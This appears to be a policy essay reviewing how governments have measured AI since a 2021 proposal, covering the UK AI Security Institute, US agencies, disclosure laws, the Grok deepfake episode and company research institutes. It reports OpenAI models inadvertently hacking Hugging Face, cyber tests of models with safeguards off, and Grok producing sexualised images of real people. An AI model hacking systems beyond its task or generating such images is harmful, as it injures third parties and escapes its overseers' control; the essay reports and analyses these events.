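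The taskforce began as an effort to build national AI capability rather than to measure AI systems. The AI Council, which advised the government, had urged ministers in December 2022 to build national capability in foundation models quickly, according to its *The UK foundation models opportunity* (2023). The law firm Akin Gump's summary of the April announcement, *The United Kingdom announces that it will devote £100 million* (2023), describes a plan to develop safe British models that would rival ChatGPT. The emphasis on safety testing grew over the following months. Leading AI companies promised in June to give the taskforce priority access to their models, and ministers announced a permanent institute at the AI safety summit that Britain hosted in November. The taskforce's work on national capability and on AI in public services stayed with the technology department.

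The paper may still have influenced what officials thought such an institute should do. Whittlestone and Clark thank Matt Clifford, who later represented the prime minister in preparing the summit, for comments and discussions. He could have carried some of their ideas into government, but the acknowledgement does not show that he did. Most likely, the paper helped make government testing of AI a familiar idea, and ChatGPT and the summit gave ministers the motive to pay for it.

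### The 2021 design and AISI compared

AISI differs from the 2021 proposal most in what it tests and how it gets access.

| | 2021 proposal | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The whole AI sector, including products, research, datasets and adoption | Mainly the most advanced general-purpose models |
| Access | Whatever an ordinary customer can buy | Voluntary agreements with developers, sometimes before release |
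| Main concerns | Bias, robustness, national competitiveness, jobs and security | Severe risks, such as hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control |
| Uses | Checking compliance, ranking products, directing research money and early warning | Informing governments and companies, and early warning |
| Starting size | Small pilot projects | £100 million for the taskforce that became AISI |

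The main benefit of a developer's cooperation is that AISI can test a model with its safeguards switched off, whereas a customer gets a finished product whose safeguards make it refuse dangerous requests. Government experts can also use secret knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks that companies do not have.

A result from December 2026 shows why this matters. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test of whether OpenAI's models could break into a simulated company network without human help. The network's designers had reviewed its security and had not deliberately left any way in. With safeguards off, both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). A well-defended company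 should be harder to attack, because the test network had no staff defending it and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.

An office with only a customer's access would have tested the model with its safeguards on, so it would have learned how well they worked but not what an attacker could do after getting round them. Governments need to know both, and the second also gives some idea of what less restricted models may be able to do later.

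The same result is mixed evidence of whether AISI is fulfilling its mission. AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026), so the result surprised the government's own specialists, but it came from a simulation rather than an attack on a real company. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their defences immediately, though they can ignore this advice. Whittlestone and Clark had feared a "measurement body" whose findings did not reach the right part of government, but in this case the findings did.

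AISI gives up some independence in exchange for deeper access to models. A government that buys a product as an ordinary customer can test it and publish an embarrassing score without anyone's permission. AISI needs the developer's cooperation for its most useful work, and a developer that disliked the results could be slower to cooperate next time. Voluntary access also cannot reveal a model that a company has chosen not to mention. *The Closing Window* (2026) therefore argues that governments should require developers to report safety incidents, stocks of hardware and their models' capabilities.

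Mulani and Whittlestone thought that compulsory or duplicate requests might lead companies to share less or worse information. They also worried that companies might stop running tests that could reveal risks, and suggested that assurances about how officials would use the results, perhaps including protection from liability, might help. These concerns are good reasons to keep detailed technical cooperation voluntary. They are less persuasive against a simple duty to tell the government that a very capable model exists, since that requires little extra work and officials cannot ask to test a model they don't know about.

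AISI is the institute that most resembles the 2021 proposal, but its work is also much narrower. It does not test each new version of commercial face recognition products, count how many hospitals or employers use AI, or rank products for buyers. Its founding document listed biased outputs and other harms to society among the institute's first priorities. But when the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it said that AISI would not focus on bias, which is the paper's main example of what a government should measure.

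AISI's choice to leave everyday systems alone was probably sensible for an institute with few specialists. Few other organisations can test how accurately a model answers questions about biological weapons, while a university can audit face recognition, as Buolamwini and Gebru showed. But universities have no duty to repeat their audits, and the human rights committee's 2026 complaints about scanning and deepfakes concerned everyday systems. Britain has built the early-warning part of the proposal without the regular statistics on ordinary AI use that it also called for.

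### The American institute and the international network

The United States put its institute inside NIST, the agency that Anthropic had wanted Congress to fund. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It continued to work on measurement. According to NIST, CAISI hosted other countries' institutes in San Diego that December to discuss automated testing. It also published draft guidance on running benchmarks and invited comments.

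The countries at that meeting belonged to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, founded in November 2024, which they renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the change reflected the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. "Measurement" was central to the 2021 paper, but politics more likely explains its use in the new name. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, describe a wider pattern of dropping "safety", and Britain and the United States had both removed it from the names of their own institutes earlier that year. Governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on how to test it, which makes measurement a convenient basis for cooperation.

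The American institute's position was much less secure by late 2026. It had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that officials there had been told to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. ABC News' version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), added that the centre was tiny, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it by September.

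These events expose a risk in the paper's recommendation that the people who measure AI should work close to policymakers. Staff who report to the White House may well have more influence on its decisions, but they may also find it harder to deliver unwelcome results. If they do not publish, neither Congress nor outside researchers can check their work, and companies have less reason to improve their scores. National statistics offices deal with a similar problem by publishing on a fixed timetable that ministers do not control, and an AI institute could do the same for any results that would not help an attacker.

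## What became of the pilot projects and predictions

The safety institutes took up only part of the 2021 proposal. Whittlestone and Clark also suggested eight pilot projects for governments, and by 2026 governments had done something similar to most of them. The paper probably caused few of these efforts, since statistics offices and defence agencies had their own reasons for starting them.

### The eight pilot projects

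| Pilot project | Closest government work | How far it had gone |
|---|---|---|
| Find out whom AI datasets leave out, and pay for new ones | Bridge2AI, a US National Institutes of Health programme begun in 2022, pays for medical datasets designed for AI | Medicine only; academics do much of the work of auditing existing datasets |
| Compare countries' AI research | The OECD's observatory publishes counts of AI papers by country | Running, but as an intergovernmental project |
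| Hold competitions to measure progress | The AI Cyber Challenge, from the US defence research agency DARPA | Finished in August 2025 |
| Fund better assessment methods in commercial fields | An £11 million British fund for AI assurance, announced in September 2025 | Small and recent |
| Track AI's use for particular job tasks | The 2025 US AI Action Plan called for a research hub at the Department of Labor | Early; AI companies hold the detailed data |
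| Record harms caused by AI | EU and Californian duties to report serious incidents | Severe cases only; a nonprofit runs the broader AI Incident Database |
| Measure adoption by sector | Business surveys by the US Census Bureau and Eurostat, the EU's statistics office | Done, and repeated regularly |
| Track who controls computing power, data and talent | A US reporting rule (2023) and an EU notification rule | US rule revoked in 2025, EU rule in force; both concern compute |

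Adoption statistics are the clearest success. Eurostat found that 8% of EU businesses with at least ten workers used AI in 2023, 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. The US Census Bureau added AI to its regular business survey in September 2023, and its first figure was 3.7%. Both series are useful for tracking change over time but poor for comparing Europe with the United States, because the American survey included the smallest employers and asked only whether a firm had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks.

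DARPA's contest came closest to the paper's idea of a competition that also serves as a measurement. The organisers planted flaws in widely used open-source software, and each team built an AI system to find and repair them without human help. In the semi-final in August 2024, the systems found 37% of the planted flaws and repaired 25%. In the final a year later, they found 77% and repaired 61%. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. The tasks changed between the rounds, so the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable. DARPA ended the contest after the final, so officials have only two sets of results.

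Governments have made less progress in monitoring AI's effect on jobs. A survey can show how many firms use AI, but the companies that run AI systems have the records of what people ask those systems to do.

### Compute and incident reports

Three sets of rules have required developers to tell a government about their most advanced models.

| | US executive order | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
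|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute that triggers the rules | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| What developers report | Training plans, security measures and safety test results | That a model has reached the threshold, or will; serious incidents | Critical safety incidents; summaries of catastrophic risks from the company's own use of its models |
| To whom | Department of Commerce | European Commission, including its AI Office | California's Office of Emergency Services |
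| How quickly | On an ongoing basis | Within two weeks for the threshold; without undue delay for incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; summaries every three months |
| When | October 2023 to January 2025 | From August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | From January 2026 |

The EU threshold is about 30 times the compute used to train GPT-3, and the other two are about 300 times. The American order came closest to the paper's last pilot project. It also required companies to report very large computing clusters, which would have shown officials who could train such models as well as who already had. President Trump revoked it on the first day of his second term.

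The federal government has since relied on voluntary promises. In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary commitments to safety practices. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

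California's incident rules are narrow. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, although a separate category covers models that deceive their developers in ways that raise catastrophic risk. In July 2026, OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and OpenAI later admitted that it could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A hack like this can fall outside the law if it injures nobody. To get early warning, governments would also want reports of near misses, as aviation regulators do.

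### Harmful deployments

Whittlestone and Clark made three predictions about what would happen if governments did not adopt their proposal. Governments adopted some of it, so what happened is only an imperfect test of the predictions.

The first prediction was that companies would exploit the lack of monitoring to release AI products that harm other people, and that governments would lack the tools to respond. Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X, is a good test because it produced deepfakes, one of the paper's four original problems. In late December 2025, many X users began asking Grok to edit photographs of real people to make them appear nearly naked, and Grok did so. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including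 about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

Governments had some tools. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and X restricted the feature that week. But Britain had been slow to prepare. In June 2025 Parliament had passed a law against creating such images without consent, but ministers did not bring the offence into force until February 2026.

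The prediction was right about the harm and partly right about the tools. Officials had known about deepfakes for years, and better statistics would not have brought the offence into force, but monitoring could still have helped. A government tester with an ordinary account and photographs of consenting volunteers could have discovered within hours that Grok would undress people in photographs. Whittlestone and Clark proposed this kind of product test, but AISI focuses on severe risks and leaves such tests to others. A campaign group supplied the best-known estimate of the scale of the harm.

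### Information gaps and hurried laws

Whittlestone and Clark also expected governments to fall further behind companies in their knowledge of AI, so that new products would surprise policymakers and lead to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking".

The gap has widened. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods.

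Officials had trouble explaining the news. On 2 December, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency, announced that there was no immediate and widespread threat. In its own notice that day, the NSA described the discoveries as "a significant threat" to the encryption of sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. Both may be accurate, since a flaw can be serious before it is easy to exploit, but the public had no way to check.

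A government with only a customer's access could not have made this discovery, because no customer could use the models. But it could have seen that something similar was coming. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described how an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, helped researchers find better attacks on two algorithms. One attack significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and the other worked against a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected systems in use, so Anthropic could publish the details. An official who followed such papers would have had a reason to ask the leading companies what their newer models could do.

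The disclosure laws would probably not have forced the companies to report the December findings. In Europe, a developer must tell the Commission when a model crosses the compute threshold, but the notice includes little about what the model has discovered. A mathematical discovery in a laboratory does not count as a serious incident because it has harmed nobody. Companies might have mentioned the findings in California's quarterly summaries, but these go to a state emergency office and cover defined catastrophic risks. The US government therefore depended on two companies choosing to report, and the next company to find such a weakness might not.

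These events fit the rest of the prediction less well. The companies had not released a harmful product, and they warned the government before the public knew. Officials also had a remedy ready. NIST had begun work in 2016 on encryption that could withstand quantum computers, and the companies say the weaknesses do not affect the resulting standards. The preparation for quantum computers therefore also helped with a threat that nobody had specifically forecast.

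Events in Europe partly support the prediction about lawmaking. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 without detailed rules for general-purpose models. Negotiators added them after ChatGPT appeared and settled the text in three days of talks in December 2023. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Whittlestone and Clark had warned that the Act would need clear standards for its conformity assessments.

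In the United States, by contrast, legislation "largely stalled", according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027 and have promised comprehensive AI legislation, so Congress may still pass a law in a hurry.

### Private measurement

The third prediction was that private companies would pay for measurement that served "narrow commercial interests". In March 2026 Clark took charge of the Anthropic Institute, the company's own research institute, which Anthropic says brings together three of its research teams. The Frontier Red Team tests the limits of what AI systems can do, Societal Impacts studies how people use them, and Economic Research follows their effects on jobs and the economy. The institute was also starting work on forecasting AI progress and on how AI will interact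 with the legal system.

Anthropic (2026) published the institute's research agenda in May. It covers AI's spread through the economy, new threats and how to withstand them, AI's effects on the people and organisations that use it, and the use of AI to build better AI. Several of the questions, such as which firms adopt AI and what happens to their workers, would fit the 2021 list of pilots. The institute plans a monthly survey of how people see AI affecting their work, and more frequent and detailed data on how they use Anthropic's systems. It hopes to provide an "early warning signal", and Whittlestone and Clark used a similar phrase for what governments should build.

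Anthropic does this work in-house because it believes researchers need close contact with the newest systems to understand their effects. Its staff can observe how AI changes their own jobs and speeds up their research, which outsiders could not easily measure. The institute's findings are also meant to influence decisions by Anthropic and by the trust that is supposed to keep the company to its public mission.

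This work is valuable, but the 2021 warning applies to it. Anthropic sells the systems that the institute studies, and neither the launch announcement nor the agenda gives the institute a right to publish against the company's wishes. The institute's usage data also come only from Anthropic's customers, who may differ from other AI users.

In October 2025, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, responded to an essay by Clark on the dangers of AI by accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for state regulation that he thought was damaging start-ups. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), he repeated the charge of regulatory capture in December 2026 against a legislative plan by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

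Some supporters of regulation are also suspicious of Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, favours regulation but doubts that the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei answers in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the company has kept informing the public about risks even when this brought accusations of hype or regulatory capture.

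Sacks's worry is reasonable in general, because costly rules can protect large companies from small competitors, but it fits California's SB 53 poorly. Anthropic supported that law, whose heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. That group includes Anthropic and excludes nearly all start-ups.

A more convincing worry is that companies will develop the parts of a policy that suit them and leave the rest vague. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found this in an OpenAI governance proposal, which was much more specific about federal law overriding state laws (preemption) than about how to measure risk or who would assess it. Governments should use the data that companies publish, because some of it exists nowhere else, but they need enough expertise of their own to notice what is missing.

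### Later answers to who should measure

Clark has also supported a third option, between government laboratories and company ones. He and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, first proposed "regulatory markets" in 2019. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, present a revised version, which would work as follows:

1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum rate at which a bank's systems may approve fraudulent transactions.
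2. Private firms develop ways to achieve it and apply for licences to act as regulators. They have to show that their methods work.
3. The government requires banks to buy the services of a licensed regulator, and the regulators compete for their business.
4. The government audits the regulators against the outcome it set.

A private regulator might, for example, build software that samples a bank's transactions and checks how the bank's AI handled them. Hadfield and Clark think such tools are essential and "unlikely to be built in the public sector". This view of government is much less hopeful than the one in the 2021 paper, which argued for in-house work.

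Hadfield and Clark also don't want to leave the rules to industry. Most of the experts who write standards at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) work for companies that will adopt them. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for ISO's 14 AI standards, under a licence that forbade them to share the documents. They argue that industry can reasonably settle the size of a screw thread, but that people who answer to the public should decide how much unequal treatment a hiring system may produce.

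Governments can set numerical targets for some outcomes. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard that requires a chatbot to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. Such a target is easy to check, but its value depends on the questions, and in China the forbidden ones reflect the government's political choices.

The main danger is that private regulators would compete by being lenient, since the companies they regulate pay them. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. Government audits could catch a careless regulator but would often miss a rare and dangerous failure. Suppose officials randomly retest ten of the 100 systems a regulator has approved. If 20 of the 100 are faulty, the officials have about a 90% chance of picking at least one faulty system. If only two are faulty,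 the chance is about 19%. The government would also need staff who could run the tests, so regulatory markets would still require much of the capacity that Whittlestone and Clark called for in 2021.

Hadfield and Clark urge governments to act quickly to make room for this model. Amodei, whom Whittlestone and Clark thanked for his comments on the 2021 paper, has proposed legislation with some of the same features. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he sets out five principles, which Stanton summarises. Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would run mandatory tests, and the government could block a release or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk. The other principles would put evaluators inside the companies, restrict the use of new models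 to build better ones, and moderate the pace of progress across the industry.

The embedded evaluators would have "roughly employee-like access" to a company's safety practices and risk controls. In 2021 Whittlestone and Clark had ruled out any access beyond a customer's. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily, and Amodei notes that the White House accord recommended similar steps. A legal requirement would matter most for companies that would rather not have evaluators, and as Amodei points out, one company's defection is enough to put the public at risk.

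Evaluators with this access could have learned of the cryptographic weaknesses while the companies were still investigating them. Whether the government also learned of them would depend on who employed the evaluators and what they were allowed to report. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the country needs "AI expertise that is not owned by AI companies". He also expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation that Congress passes, and thinks a bipartisan majority large enough to override a veto is unlikely.
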